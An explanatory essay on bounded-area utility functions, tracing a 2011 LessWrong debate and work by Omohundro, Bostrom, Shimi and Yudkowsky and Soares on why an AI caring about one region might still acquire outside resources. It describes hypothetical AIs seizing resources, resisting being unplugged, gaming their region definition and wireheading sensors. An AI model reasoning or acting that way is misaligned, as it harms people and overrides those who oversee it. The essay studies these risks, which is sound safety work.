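# Bounded-area utility functions: why an AI that cares only about a small region might consume the rest of the universe

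## The proposal and the first objection to it

A bounded-area utility function is a goal for an artificial agent that depends only on what happens inside one specified region of the world, such as a town or a laboratory. The idea comes from discussions of AI safety, as a possible way to make a very capable AI harmless to almost everybody. The usual objection is that the AI would still use the rest of the world as raw material and machinery for improving its own region. Both the idea and the objection appear in a short 2011 post on LessWrong, an online forum about human reasoning and the risks of advanced AI.

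### The London meet-up

The post *The Friendly AI Game* begins with a conversation at a recent gathering of the forum's London readers. Someone whose name the post's author could not remember had suggested an AI that cares about some small geographical area and "doesn't give two hoots about what happens outside that area". Another participant, "Cipergoth", answered that this AI would probably convert the rest of the universe into "a factory to make its small area more awesome". "Cipergoth" is almost certainly the user ciphergoth, who also supplied a homework topic for *London Meetup on 2011/1/2*, the announcement of an earlier gathering.

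The post's author was probably the user bentarm, who comments on the replies as a host would. One comment under *The Friendly AI Game* dates from 18 March 2011, so the conversation most likely took place on 6 March, in the Shakespeare's Head, a pub near Holborn. The organiser promised in *London meetup, Sunday 2011-03-06 14:00, near Holborn (reminder)* (2011) to put a big picture of a paperclip on the table so that people could find the group. Attendees remembered between nine and a dozen others. One of them, new to the forum, later described himself as "the David who talked a lot despite knowing nothing at all about AI".

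The person who made the suggestion later said so in the comments on *The Friendly AI Game*. He did not think he had presented it as "a definite solution", and hoped he had offered it as something that other people had obviously considered already. A user called DavidAgain defended this comment in the replies, so he is its likely author and quite possibly the talkative David from the pub. He called the suggestion the "geographically localised trial idea", and the word "trial" leaves some doubt about what he had in mind. It could mean that the AI's builders would allow it to act only in one place. Ciphergoth replied to the post's version, in which the AI is free to act anywhere but has a goal that refers to one place.

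Ciphergoth also remarked that one could make a "fun game" out of finding the ways in which proposed goals for an AI go horribly wrong, and the post's author started one. Players were to post a goal, stated as exactly as they could, and others would explain why a superhuman intelligence with that goal would do something hideous. The author thought the game would be fun and might help convince people that the problem is hard, with an outside chance that somebody would find a better goal than any so far. A disclaimer warned that a goal nobody could break would still not be proven safe. The author also worried that players would keep adding conditions to escape each objection, and come to think that the whole problem was a matter of writing a long enough list of special cases. The local AI is easy to patch this way, because one can readily think of a clause that forbids the factory and then another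 that fixes the first. The thread ran to 178 comments, with entries that included a question-answering machine and an AI whose only task was to bake a cheesecake.

### Friendly AI and utility functions

"Friendly", with a capital F, was a technical term on the forum. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), had used it for a benevolent AI and described the design features and cognitive architecture he thought such a system would require. Friendliness in this sense is a property of the AI's goals, so an AI that would do harm if it could is not Friendly, even if it is securely contained. A commenter in the 2011 thread wrote that a Friendly AI acts "to maximize an expected utility based on human values".

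The local AI does not meet that standard, and it is not clear that its proposer wanted it to. An AI that cares only about one small area does not care what people value anywhere else, so at most it would be harmless. The commenter Manfred drew this distinction when he said the cheesecake baker was "only harmless because of the minor nature of its goals". In his abstract, Yudkowsky asks whether a future AI's actions will be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", which treats "uncaring" as the opposite of "safe". The local AI is uncaring about nearly everything, by design, so the suggestion in the pub conflicted with an assumption that was already in the field's vocabulary ten years earlier.

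A utility function is a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. An outcome here can be an entire future. The commenter benelliott made this point to a player who had assumed that an agent adds up its utility moment by moment: decision theory and game theory usually attach a single number to each complete future, with no adding up required. Since an agent seldom knows which future will follow from a plan, it also needs a way to compare gambles. The expected utility of a plan is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

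$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

Here $a$ is a plan, $o$ runs over the outcomes that could follow from it, $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of $o$ given $a$, and $U(o)$ is the utility of $o$. A maximiser is an agent that picks the available plan with the highest expected utility.

Suppose an AI cares only about a walled garden, in the sense that its utility depends only on the state of the garden, whether or not the AI has feelings. A future in which the plants flourish has utility 100, and one in which drought kills them has utility 0. If the AI waters the plants from rain barrels inside the wall, they have a 90 per cent chance of flourishing, so the plan's expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90. A plan with a 95 per cent chance would have an expected utility of 95, and a maximiser would choose it. The AI has no notion of a good enough result unless its designers write one into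 the utility function, and it gives no weight to effort, custom or manners unless these affect the plants.

People on LessWrong had a reason for talking about AI in these terms. *So You Want to Save the World*, a survey of open problems in AI safety, borrows researcher Steve Omohundro's idea of a "rationally shaped" AI, one that is as economically rational as its limitations allow. Such an AI has beliefs and a utility function that represents its desires, and it tries to maximise that function's expected value. According to the survey, it seems hard to predict what an AI without a utility function will do or to tell whether it will be Friendly. Some players of the 2011 game doubted the whole approach. AlephNeil thought it "extremely implausible" that anyone could program a particular utility function into a general AI. The suggestion about the small area and ciphergoth's reply to it both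 assume that the AI is a maximiser.

### The appeal of an AI with local concerns

The paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to bring about as many paperclips as possible, and which ends up turning everything within reach into paperclips. Many imagined AI disasters similarly start in one building and spread until they have used up the planet. The paperclip maximiser's goal itself gives it a reason to spread, because a paperclip on an asteroid counts for just as much as one on a desk, so the AI can do better by turning asteroids into paperclips too.

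The garden AI has no such motive. A rose on an asteroid or in the next street adds nothing to its utility. If the trouble with the paperclip maximiser is that its utility depends on what happens everywhere, then an AI whose utility depends on only one place seems like a direct and fairly easy fix. Its designers would have to specify where the garden is and what makes it a good garden, but not what is good for the human race.

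This last advantage is considerable. The players of the 2011 game argued at length over coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal under which an AI would work out what people would want if they were wiser and better informed, and then act on it. They could not agree on whose wishes to include or whether the result would be any good. A garden AI seems to avoid most of this dispute, because people beyond the wall still decide things for themselves. Mistakes also seem less serious. If the designers describe a good garden badly and the AI fills the beds with plastic flowers, only one garden is lost. This may be what the proposer meant by "trial".

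All these advantages depend on the inference that an AI that wants nothing for the outside will do nothing to it. The inference seems safe because it usually holds for people. A man who cares only about his own garden will usually leave the rest of the street alone, but the street is also protected by the limits on what he can do alone, by neighbours who would complain and by police who would come. If he had the abilities of a superhuman intelligence and nobody could restrain him, only his lack of interest in the street would protect it.

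### Value as an end and value as a means

Ciphergoth's objection to that step rests on an old distinction between terminal and instrumental value. A thing has terminal value for an agent if the agent values it for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is useful for getting something else. To most gardeners a hose has only instrumental value, and they would give it up without regret if the plants could water themselves. A bounded-area utility function confines terminal value to the region, but things anywhere can still have instrumental value.

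Now suppose a stream runs past the garden, outside the wall. If the AI diverts it through the flower beds, the plants have a 99 per cent chance of flourishing. That plan has an expected utility of 99, against 90 for the rain barrels, so a maximiser diverts the stream, and a farm downstream loses its water. The AI has no wish to hurt the farm, and it may have predicted the farm's ruin in perfect detail. The ruin does not lower the plan's expected utility, because a future with flourishing plants has utility 100 whether or not the farm survives.

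Ciphergoth's factory is like this stream, but on a very large scale. The same reasoning applies to metal, energy and land, and a highly capable AI would know of many more ways to use them than a gardener does. The reply about the factory applies instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, to a goal limited to a small region.

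The reply is only a sketch of an argument, though. It is a single sentence in the post, qualified by "probably" and given without a derivation. The wording may not be ciphergoth's, since the author was recalling a conversation in a pub. The game that followed lends the reply little support. To break an entry, a player only had to describe a possible disaster, whereas ciphergoth had said that this one would probably happen. Johnicholas, one of the busier players, told another commenter that he wanted amusing science fiction and was "not trying to create serious arguments".

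The reply also combines two claims that need different amounts of support. The stream makes it believable that the AI would use things outside its region, but not that it would use everything outside it. If a modest quantity of water, soil and attention makes a garden as good as it can be, the AI might take what it needs from nearby and stop. Anyone defending the factory has to explain how the output of a galaxy would improve a small area.

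Even the modest claim depends on what the alternatives are. Suppose there is deep groundwater under the flower beds, and a well inside the wall would give the plants a 99.5 per cent chance. If the AI must choose between the well and the stream, it digs the well, and the farm keeps its water. The AI cares no more about the farm than before; it chooses the well because its expected utility is half a point higher. The proposer hoped that the world beyond the wall would usually be like this second farm, with nothing more useful to the AI than what it already had inside. Ciphergoth thought it would probably be like the first. Neither disputed that the AI would have no wishes about the farm, but they disagreed about whether an AI with no wishes about a place would leave it alone.

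## What it means for an AI to care only about one region

Ciphergoth and the local AI's proposer both assumed that the AI would have no wishes about anything outside its area. To put this exactly, let a history $h$ be a complete account of what happens everywhere and at every time. Let $R$ be the region, which is a fixed set of places, and write $h|_R$ for the part of the history that takes place there. A utility function $U$ is a bounded-area utility function for $R$ if there is some function $f$ such that, for every possible history,

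$$U(h) = f(h|_R)$$

Equivalently, a utility function is a bounded-area function exactly when any two histories that agree inside the region get the same utility, even if they differ everywhere else. $f$ can be any function, from a count of roses to a very subtle judgement of what makes a garden beautiful.

The outside still matters to the AI's decisions. Let $r$ be one possible history of the region. Grouping together all the complete histories that contain $r$ gives

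$$EU(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a)\,U(h) = \sum_r P(r \mid a)\,f(r)$$

The utilities no longer depend directly on what happens outside the region, but the probabilities still do. If an AI cares only about a garden, rain in the hills changes the chance that the garden gets enough water, so the AI may have good reason to learn meteorology.

### Indifference to the outside

An AI that cares only about the garden has no preference about the farm downstream, which is different from wanting the farm to stay as it is. Suppose the garden flourishes in two histories, but the farm survives in the first and fails in the second. The garden AI gives both histories a utility of 100. An AI that wanted the farm to stay as it is might give them 100 and 60, and one that wanted the farm to fail might give them 60 and 100. Neither of these last two AIs has a bounded-area utility function, because each gives different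 utilities to histories that are identical inside the garden wall.

Suppose a switch floods the farm but has no effect on the garden. The AI that values the farm leaves the switch alone, and would give up some of the garden's water to stop anyone else from pressing it. The garden AI is indifferent to whether the switch is pressed. Exact ties like this are rare, though. As with the stream and the well, even a one-in-a-million difference to the garden's chances would determine whether the garden AI pressed the switch.

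*Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) describes a baker whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake. The baker doesn't care if the oven is a molten pile of metal ten minutes after the cake is done. An AI that valued keeping everything outside its region exactly as it is would be a different kind of nuisance, since it might stop a farmer from building a barn.

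### Other meanings of "bounded"

"Bounded utility function" usually means, as in mathematics, a function whose values never go past some limit, rather than one that covers only a limited area. An entry in *The Friendly AI Game* used the phrase in the usual sense for an AI that would reach its highest possible utility by putting 100 dollars in a bank account and would then shut down.

Both senses of "bounded" came up in a discussion of Drexler's (2019) report *Reframing Superintelligence*, which argued that highly capable AI need not be a single agent with plans for the world. It could instead be a large collection of services, each performing a task such as translating a text. In a summary of the same name, Rohin Shah (2019) granted that one could probably model each service as a rational agent, "albeit with a bounded utility function". In the comments, a reader tried to clarify this with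 the example of a trained neural network that cares only about the numbers it outputs. Another reader, who had expected "bounded" to describe the function's range (its outputs), asked whether it described the range or the domain (its inputs). The first reader replied that it was certainly not the range, and that "domain" was possibly right but not very informative, because the point was which parts of spacetime the AI cares about. The first reader also conceded that "bounded utility function" was not an ideal name.

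The garden AI's utility function $U$ takes complete histories as inputs, like any other utility function, but its value doesn't depend on most of what is in them. Only $f$ has the smaller domain, so "domain" is not quite the right word for the garden AI either.

The reader in that exchange identified the idea with Drexler's phrase "bounded scope and duration", but the garden AI is bounded only in scope. It cares about its garden for as long as the garden exists, whereas a translation service has nothing left to do once it has translated the sentence. Drexler argues that an AI whose task is bounded in both scope and duration gains nothing from long-term goals such as acquiring resources. That argument does not cover an AI with a small area and no end date. He also recommends adding penalties for resource use and for side effects that matter to people. With bounds alone, he writes, remote effects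 "contribute no value", so the AI does not aim at them. The penalties would give it a reason to reduce them.

At least five other limits are easy to mistake for a bounded area. The table starts with an AI that wants plants to flourish everywhere and forever and applies one limit at a time.

| Limit | What it restricts | What it leaves free | How the gardening AI behaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded area | Which places count towards utility | Where the AI acts and what it uses | Cares only about the walled garden, but may divert a stream ten miles away |
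| Cap on utility | How much utility there is to gain | Which places count, and the means | Gains nothing from more plants beyond a certain number |
| Deadline | Which times count | Which places count, and the means | Makes plants flourish until Friday, even if this kills them on Saturday |
| Limited sphere of influence | Which places the AI can or may affect | What it cares about | Plants only inside the wall, and would gain by getting past it |
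| Limited budget of means | How much water, money or computing power it may use | What it cares about and where it acts | Spends its thousand litres wherever they help the most plants |
| Limited capability | What it is able to work out and do | What it cares about | Would take the whole county's water if it knew how |

Proposals often combine several of these. In Shah's summary, a service delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, so it has a budget and a deadline. *Bounded AI might be viable*, Mateusz's 2025 proposal from the research group Convergence Analysis, calls for AI systems that are good at one field and too weak elsewhere to be dangerous, with effects confined to that field. For example, a laboratory assistant could design experiments but would understand human psychology too poorly to persuade people to let it out of the laboratory. This limits the assistant's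 capability and sphere of influence, but the assistant might still care about the whole world.

### Distance and size

Adam Shimi (2020), in *Locality of Goals*, came closer to the idea of a bounded area. He wanted a measure of how far from an AI one has to look to check whether it has achieved its goal. Take a model of the world with the AI in it, and find the radius $r_{\min}$ of the smallest ball, centred on the AI, that contains everything needed for the check. Then

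$$\text{locality} \propto \frac{1}{r_{\min}}$$

The goal "my sensor reaches the number 23" is about as local as a goal can be. Keeping a room at 23 °C is less local, and preventing every death from cancer in the world is much less local still. If the model includes time, the radius also measures how far into the past or future one has to look. For a robot, twitching as much as possible in the next second is a more local goal than continuing to twitch forever.

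Shimi separated what a system cares about from how it learns about the world, so the garden AI's interest in meteorology would not make its goal any less local. He did not think more local goals were always safer. An AI with a goal in the environment may seek resources and destroy things that the goal leaves out. An AI whose goal is a sensor reading may "wirehead", which means getting the reading by tampering with the sensor. The garden's designers would face this choice in deciding whether the AI should care about the garden or the camera that watches it. The camera is a much smaller region, but the AI could satisfy a goal based on it by holding a photograph of roses in front of the lens.

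A commenter objected that the measure mixes distance with size, since caring about one vase on the far side of the galaxy gets the same score as caring about the entire galaxy. If the garden has a radius of 50 metres and the AI runs in a data centre 500 kilometres away, Shimi's ball has a radius of 500.05 kilometres. An AI that cared about everything within that distance of the data centre would get the same score, although its region would have about 100 million times the area of the garden. The commenter suggested adding up the radii of smaller balls that together cover whatever matters, which is closer to what people usually mean by a small area. The commenter also noted that checking whether a goal has been met can require an AI to look much further than the goal itself does. An AI that had to be certain it had eaten an ice cream could search its entire future and never be sure, since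 a clever magician might have fooled it.

It can also be hard to tell from an AI's behaviour how far its goal reaches. Imagine an AI that wants Mars to be green and learns about Mars only through a telescope. Let $o$ be the pictures it sees and $a$ the commands it gives, and define a new function

$$u'(o,a) = \mathbb{E}[U(h) \mid o, a]$$

An AI that maximised $u'$ would make the same choices, although $u'$ refers only to pictures and commands inside the AI's own building. The two functions differ when the AI learns something new. If it finds out that the telescope has a green filter, the expected value of each picture changes, so $u'$ changes while $U$ stays the same. Calling an AI's goal local is therefore a claim about the utility function that stays fixed as the AI learns, and watching the AI water the roses for a few weeks would not show whether that claim is true.

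### France, GPS and the moving room

The region in the definition is fixed, but the designers still have to tell the AI which region it is. They could use coordinates, a name or a description of what is there. One player of the 2011 game, who wanted to restrict an AI's sphere of influence to a geographical area, saw problems with names and coordinates. An AI confined to "France" might annex the rest of the world. An AI confined by GPS location might hack the satellites so that they showed different coordinates. The player advised defining the area in several ways.

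This player was worried about where the AI could act, but the same tricks would work for an AI with a limited area of concern. If its utility is the number of flourishing roses in France, then annexing Belgium adds all the Belgian roses at a stroke. If its utility is the average quality of French gardens, it could give the worst ones to Belgium. In both cases the region has come to depend on the history:

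$$U(h) = f(h|_{R(h)})$$

Two histories might be identical everywhere within France's old borders and differ only in a treaty signed in Brussels, yet they would get different utilities. A function like this fails the test for a bounded area. The obvious fix is to define $R$ as the land that made up France on a particular date, whatever anyone calls it later.

Using several definitions of the region at once only partly helps. If a place counts only when both the maps and the satellites place it in France, annexing Belgium is no longer enough to make it count. But the AI loses utility if somebody else redraws the maps or the satellites drift, so it has a reason to take control of both, even though they are outside the region.

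If the region is a fixed piece of ground, the AI could also remove everything the designers liked about it, throwing the old garden over the wall and trucking in better soil and roses. Designers attached to particular rose bushes might define the region as wherever those bushes are, but then the region would move whenever the bushes did. The commenter on Shimi's post raised this problem for the thermostat's room, which somebody could move to the other side of the continent, or split into four pieces and send to four different galaxies. The commenter concluded that for almost any goal about the environment, there is no limit to how far one might have to look.

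### Facts that depend on the outside

The goal of making a garden the finest in the world is not a bounded-area goal, though it sounds local, because whether the garden is the finest depends on all the other gardens. Two histories in which the garden is exactly the same would get different utilities if rival gardens did well in one and badly in the other. An AI with this goal could improve the garden or poison its rivals, so it has a direct reason to harm people outside. The garden's fame, its market value and the rarity of its plants also depend on things outside it.

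A view of the mountains is harder to include, because a bounded-area utility function can give value to the light that enters the garden but not to the mountains themselves. If the AI put up a painted screen outside the wall that sent in exactly the same light, the utility would not change. Nor would it change if the AI replaced a rose that the owner's grandmother bred with a perfect copy, unless the designers extended the region back in time to include the grandmother's greenhouse. People often love a garden for reasons like these, and a designer who wanted a strictly bounded goal would have to leave them out or find substitutes inside the wall.

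### Finding the region again after the physics changes

The AI also has to keep track of its region as its theories improve. Suppose its designers give it a model in which space is a grid of cells, and define the garden as a list of cells. If the AI later adopts a physics without cells, the list no longer refers to anything, and the AI needs a rule for finding the garden in the new theory. Some researchers call this an ontological crisis. A sensible rule might be easy to state for a garden and a modest change in physics, but the designers would have to state it before they knew the new physics.

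An entry in *The Friendly AI Game* had a similar problem. The player proposed running an AI inside a simulated universe like the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The AI would have a single bounded-area goal, which was to spell out the answer to a formal question in a particular spot on the grid. It would start out completely certain that nothing existed outside the grid. Another player imagined a cosmic ray hitting the computer and changing the grid in a way that broke the rules. From this, the AI would eventually work out that its universe was a small part of a much larger one.

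The AI would then have to decide whether "the spot" was a pattern in the simulation or the memory chips that store the pattern. If it settled on the chips, its region would be hardware in a room it was never supposed to know about. One reply suggested computing each cell several times and halting the program if the results disagreed. This would make the discovery less likely, but it would not help once the AI had made it.

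### Adding up regions

Bounded-area utility functions belong to a larger family. Divide the world into regions $R_1, \dots, R_n$. A utility function is additive over these regions if each one gets a score of its own and the total utility is the sum of the scores:

$$U(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(h|_{R_i})$$

The garden AI's utility function has this form, with a score of zero for every region except the garden. The paperclip maximiser's does too, if each region's score is the number of paperclips in it.

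Critics object that additive functions favour repeating a single pattern everywhere. Suppose there are $n$ regions, all alike and with the same scoring function $u$, and the pattern $p^*$ gets the highest score. The total score cannot exceed $n \times u(p^*)$, and the AI can reach this total by filling every region with $p^*$. Adding a preference for variety does not necessarily help, because the best result may then be a mixture of patterns, and the AI would fill the universe with samples from that mixture. The argument assumes that the AI can arrange each region separately. If the regions share a limited supply of water, for example, the AI may have to accept a lower score in some of them.

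Most people would probably say that a second copy of a beautiful garden is worth less than the first, and that a billionth is worth hardly anything. An additive utility function that gives each copy the same score wherever it is cannot express this. But choosing a replacement is hard, because the set of all possible utility functions is too broad to reason about and any narrower set needs some structure of its own.

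The garden AI would not spread its garden to other planets, but the same problem can come up inside the wall if $f$ adds up scores for separate plots. If a plot of roses scores 10 points, a plot of lavender 9 and a bench 2, the AI gets the highest total by planting roses in every plot, which leaves no lavender or benches.

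## Why an AI would use what it does not care about

The garden AI diverted a farm's stream when that was its best source of water, and left the stream alone when it had a better well inside the wall. Its goal was the same both times. Whether such an AI uses the outside therefore depends partly on what is out there and how easily the AI can get it. Numbered premises show where those facts come in:

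1. The AI's utility depends only on what happens inside its region.
2. Something outside could make the region better, or make its good state more certain.
3. The AI can get this thing at a cost to the region that is smaller than the gain.
4. Nothing in the AI's goal or situation counts against taking it.
5. The AI is a maximiser.

If all five are true, the AI takes the thing. The same reasoning applies to the next useful thing, so the AI keeps taking things from outside the region as long as doing so benefits the region on balance.

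"Cost" in premise (3) means only a loss of expected utility for the garden. The stream raises that utility by 9 points, from 90 to 99. Suppose digging the channel uses pipe that the AI would otherwise have put into a greenhouse, a loss of 2 points, and the risk that the farmer comes back and damages the wall subtracts 1 more. The AI still gains 6 points, so it digs the channel. If the farmer owned a bulldozer and the expected damage came to 10 points, the AI would leave the stream alone. The AI does not count the farmer's bankruptcy in either case. "Taking" can include buying the water, which the AI would do if the price were vegetables worth 1 point to the garden.

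Part of premise (4) follows from premise (1), because a goal that refers only to the garden cannot include preserving a stream elsewhere for its own sake. Some critics of the wider thesis about resources have correctly pointed out that a very intelligent AI might value unspoiled nature, or frugality for its own sake, and so have reasons not to expand. But an AI that values unspoiled nature beyond the wall does not have a bounded-area utility function. Premise (4) also assumes that the AI has no better plan, such as the well, and that no lock or built-in restriction stops it from draining the stream.

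Designers can choose any function of what happens in the garden, so they could give a low score to every history in which something arrives from outside. This AI would not pipe in the stream. But rain, seeds and the neighbours' cats also arrive from outside, so the AI would have a reason to act beyond the garden to keep them out, including by interfering with the clouds, the neighbours and the cats.

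### From the chess robot to the small volume of space

The general argument is older than the conversation in the London pub. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that an AI with a harmless goal may still do harm. He listed several "drives", tendencies that an advanced AI will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them, including a drive to acquire resources. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk he gave in March 2008, he named the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. He said that having more of them helps with almost any goal, and that the AI does not start out with any concern about whom it hurts in getting them.

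*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a robot whose goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. The robot needs computing power and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it has reasons to break into computers and rob banks. If a roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has a reason to kill him, since its utility function gives no negative weight to murder.

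The chess robot, though, values a win equally wherever it happens, so it might want Mars simply as somewhere to play. The garden AI, whose goal is local, needs a different reason to go there.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, named the general thesis "instrumental convergence". He avoided the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reasons to fill in a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. He then considered a superintelligence whose only final goal concerned "some particular small volume of space", such as its original home planet. He wrote that even this AI would have instrumental reasons to harvest resources from the rest of the universe. It could use them to build computers that calculate better ways of using what is in the region, and to build stronger defences around it.

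Bostrom's argument relies heavily on expansion taking few resources. With mature technology, an AI could launch a von Neumann probe, a spaceship that repairs and copies itself. The copies would launch further copies, so the AI could colonise much of the observable universe with roughly the resources needed for one successful probe, provided no other intelligent life was in the way. Even a slight benefit to the home region could then justify the launch.

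He also considered whether an impatient AI would eventually stop. Suppose the AI multiplies the value of anything $t$ years away by $\delta^t$, where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. A probe launched in year $t$ costs $c$ and brings a benefit $b$ after a further $k$ years. The launch is worthwhile if

$$\delta^{t+k}\,b > \delta^{t}\,c \quad\text{or, equivalently,}\quad \delta^{k}\,b > c$$

The launch date doesn't affect whether a probe is worth sending, because discounting a later launch to today's values shrinks what the AI gains and what it gives up by the same factor. An AI that would send a probe today would also plan to send one in a hundred million years if the gains and losses were the same then.

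Bostrom's conclusion applies mainly to an AI with no serious rivals. An AI that needed too many resources for spaceflight might not find expansion worthwhile, and a late starter might find that others had already taken everything. He added that an AI unsure whether it had powerful rivals would face strategic considerations that nobody yet fully understood. His claim was also weaker than that of ciphergoth, who said that the AI would probably convert the universe, whereas Bostrom said that it would have reasons to harvest it and that the process "might well continue indefinitely".

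Other philosophers doubt the general thesis. J. Dmitri Gallow tested it with decision theory in *Instrumental Convergence?* and concluded that if an AI's desires are random, one should not give better than even odds that its choices will promote resource acquisition. But the numbered argument does not depend on how many possible goals favour taking resources. It is about one kind of goal, and whether anything outside the region the AI cares about would help achieve it.

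### What the outside could do for a garden

Most of the disagreement is about premise (2). A gardener with a few hundred square metres soon has enough manure and has no obvious use for the matter in Jupiter. The garden AI, however, has at least four possible uses for resources outside its garden, and extra resources would stop helping with some of these sooner than with others.

An AI that cares only about roses in a walled garden could bring in water, soil and lamplight from outside, and send out rubbish, waste heat and its own hardware. A computer inside the wall takes up space where roses could grow, so even a fairly modest AI would rather keep its computers outside. The garden can absorb only so much in a year, but the goal has no end date and the Sun will not shine forever. An AI that wants roses for as long as possible therefore has a reason to store fuel for lamps, and every extra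 tonne may mean a few more days of roses.

An AI that cares only about a garden would run out of uses for manure sooner than it ran out of uses for computation. A garden of 100 plots, each with a choice of ten plants, has $10^{100}$ possible layouts, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A clever AI could rule out most of them without checking each one, but more computing power might still help it find a better layout or predict a frost more accurately. A player in *The Friendly AI Game* parodied this demand for computation by asking a question-answering AI whether the answer to life, the universe and everything is 42. The AI replied that it would first have to turn the solar system into computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. The garden AI would stop if it proved that it had the best possible plan, or if a better one was unlikely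 to justify the resources needed to search for it.

One suggestion from 2012 was to give a local AI a rule against trusting any computation run outside its region. If anyone could state such a rule exactly, it would remove much of the AI's motive for building computers outside the region, but the AI would still have a reason to take water and fuel from there.

The garden also needs defending, and many defences work better at a distance. It is far easier to deflect an asteroid years before it arrives than just before it hits. Omohundro pointed out that damage is usually confined to one place, which gives an AI a reason to keep copies of its data, and of itself, in many places. This applies even to an AI that cares about only one garden, since a single fire could otherwise destroy both the garden and the AI.

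The threats include people, who may have other plans for the land or build a rival AI. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everybody. On the book's website, in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, they imagine an AI whose only goal is to paint a particular car red. It could still surround the car with defences so that nobody could ever paint it blue. An AI protecting something until the end of time might also prepare for aliens who arrive millions of years from now. These threats do not get smaller when the AI cares about a smaller region, such as a single car.

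Finally, the AI could check its work. Bostrom's example is an AI that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. It would continue as long as no alternative had a higher expected utility. A player of the 2011 game imagined an AI that had reached its highest possible utility and then used everything it had to make sure that no demon was deceiving it.

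The value of this use is easy to exaggerate, because testing the garden is worthwhile only while there may be a fault that the AI could both find and fix. Suppose there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the garden is flourishing and a 0.1 per cent chance that it has a hidden disease. A test catches nine cases in ten and never gives a false alarm. If the AI runs the test and does nothing about the result, the chance that the garden is flourishing is still 99.9 per cent on average. If it cures any disease it finds, the chance rises to 99.99 per cent. Doing the same with a second, equally good independent test would raise it to 99.999 per cent.

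Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI that is never certain it has succeeded, so it uses the universe's resources to keep raising its confidence. The garden AI would not want certainty for its own sake, because its confidence is a state of its computer, which may be outside the garden.

The AI also has to divide its resources among these uses. Under Omohundro's "resource balance principle", an AI should shift resources between its parts until adding a little more to any part would raise expected utility by the same amount. In the garden example, once the beds have all the water they can hold, the AI puts its next effort into better forecasts or into moving an asteroid. It stops only when no further step in any use would bring a net gain in expected utility.

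Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with a diver, who will fight for air when her equipment fails but does not stockpile oxygen at home. If she also has one desire that she can never fully satisfy, her desires as a whole can never be satisfied. For the garden AI, extra resources would stop helping with water and soil fairly early, and might stop helping with planning. They are most likely to keep helping with defence and stored fuel, because a garden with a future always faces some risk. The gains could still shrink quickly, and even an endless series of them can add up to very little.

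### Familiar reassurances

People often offer reasons why an AI would not use up the world. *Resources for Chapter 5*, another page on the book's website, lists several that the book answers, including the hope that AIs will find people valuable as trading partners. Most of the common ones amount to denying one of the five premises.

| Reassurance | Premise it contradicts | Usual reply |
|---|---|---|
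| The AI would care about people at least a little | (1) Only the region counts | Perhaps, but then its goal is not a bounded-area one |
| The AI would live in a digital world | (2) Something outside would help | Computers need metal, power and cooling |
| The AI would soon have enough | (2) Something outside would help | It may always have another risk to reduce |
| People would fight back | (3) The gain exceeds the cost | A much more capable AI might find resistance cheap to overcome |
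| Somebody would unplug it | (4) Nothing in its situation counts against taking | The AI would have a reason to prevent this first |
| The AI would be too lazy | (5) The AI is a maximiser | A lazy AI might build a hard-working one |

The reply about the digital world is stronger than it looks. *Wouldn't AI only care about the digital realm?*, also from the book's website, compares the AI to human beings, who evolved on the surface of the Earth and have no particular feelings about what lies a hundred metres down. They dug enormous mines anyway, because they wanted things made of metal. They also make silage, which they don't eat, to feed the cattle they eat. People value only a thin layer of the world as an end, and treat the rest as a source of useful things. In this respect they are quite like the garden AI, with everything underground corresponding to the region outside the garden. The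 comparison is also less alarming in one way, because people have left nearly all the rock where it was. Premise (3) fails when ore is worth less than it costs to extract, so mining companies stop digging.

Researchers have also defended the hope that the AI would soon have enough. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended preferences that take few resources to satisfy are not intrinsically dangerous. They become dangerous when the AI's best way to satisfy them is to get around its developers' control. Similarly, almost anyone would lie or steal for food if they had no other way to eat, but when food is cheap, a person can get hungry and still be good. The garden AI's developers could apply this argument by giving it more water than it could ever use. It would be harder to give it all the safety it could use, because they can't control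 how many possible threats there are.

The reply about laziness comes from *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a man who hates work and sees a chance to create a servant to do all of it for him from now on. Even if the man is harmless, the servant might not be. They also predict that training an AI to be lazy would produce only a surface patch, though the story of the servant does not confirm this.

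### From using something to using everything

Another reason for reassurance, consistent with all the premises, is that the universe is large, so an AI that wants metal and sunlight could get them from somewhere other than the Earth. Someone who makes this argument may accept that the AI would use things outside its region and deny only that it would use the things people need. Those are separate claims, and so is the claim that the AI would use everything it can reach.

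The five premises establish that the AI uses something outside. That could be one bucket of water from a stream that nobody would miss.

Showing that the AI would use what people depend on also requires showing that the AI and people need some of the same things, and that the AI would take enough to matter. *But why would the AI kill us?* considers an AI that is truly indifferent to people, and points out that the biosphere contains a lot of energy, which is why animals eat plants and one another. Soares put it more briefly on the Clearer Thinking podcast, saying that if an AI does not care about people and uses the world's resources for its own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. He and Yudkowsky compare this with the fate of chimpanzees. Many humans like chimpanzees and hardly any wish them harm, but humans want land and timber, and they have cleared the chimpanzees' forest despite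 having plenty of land elsewhere.

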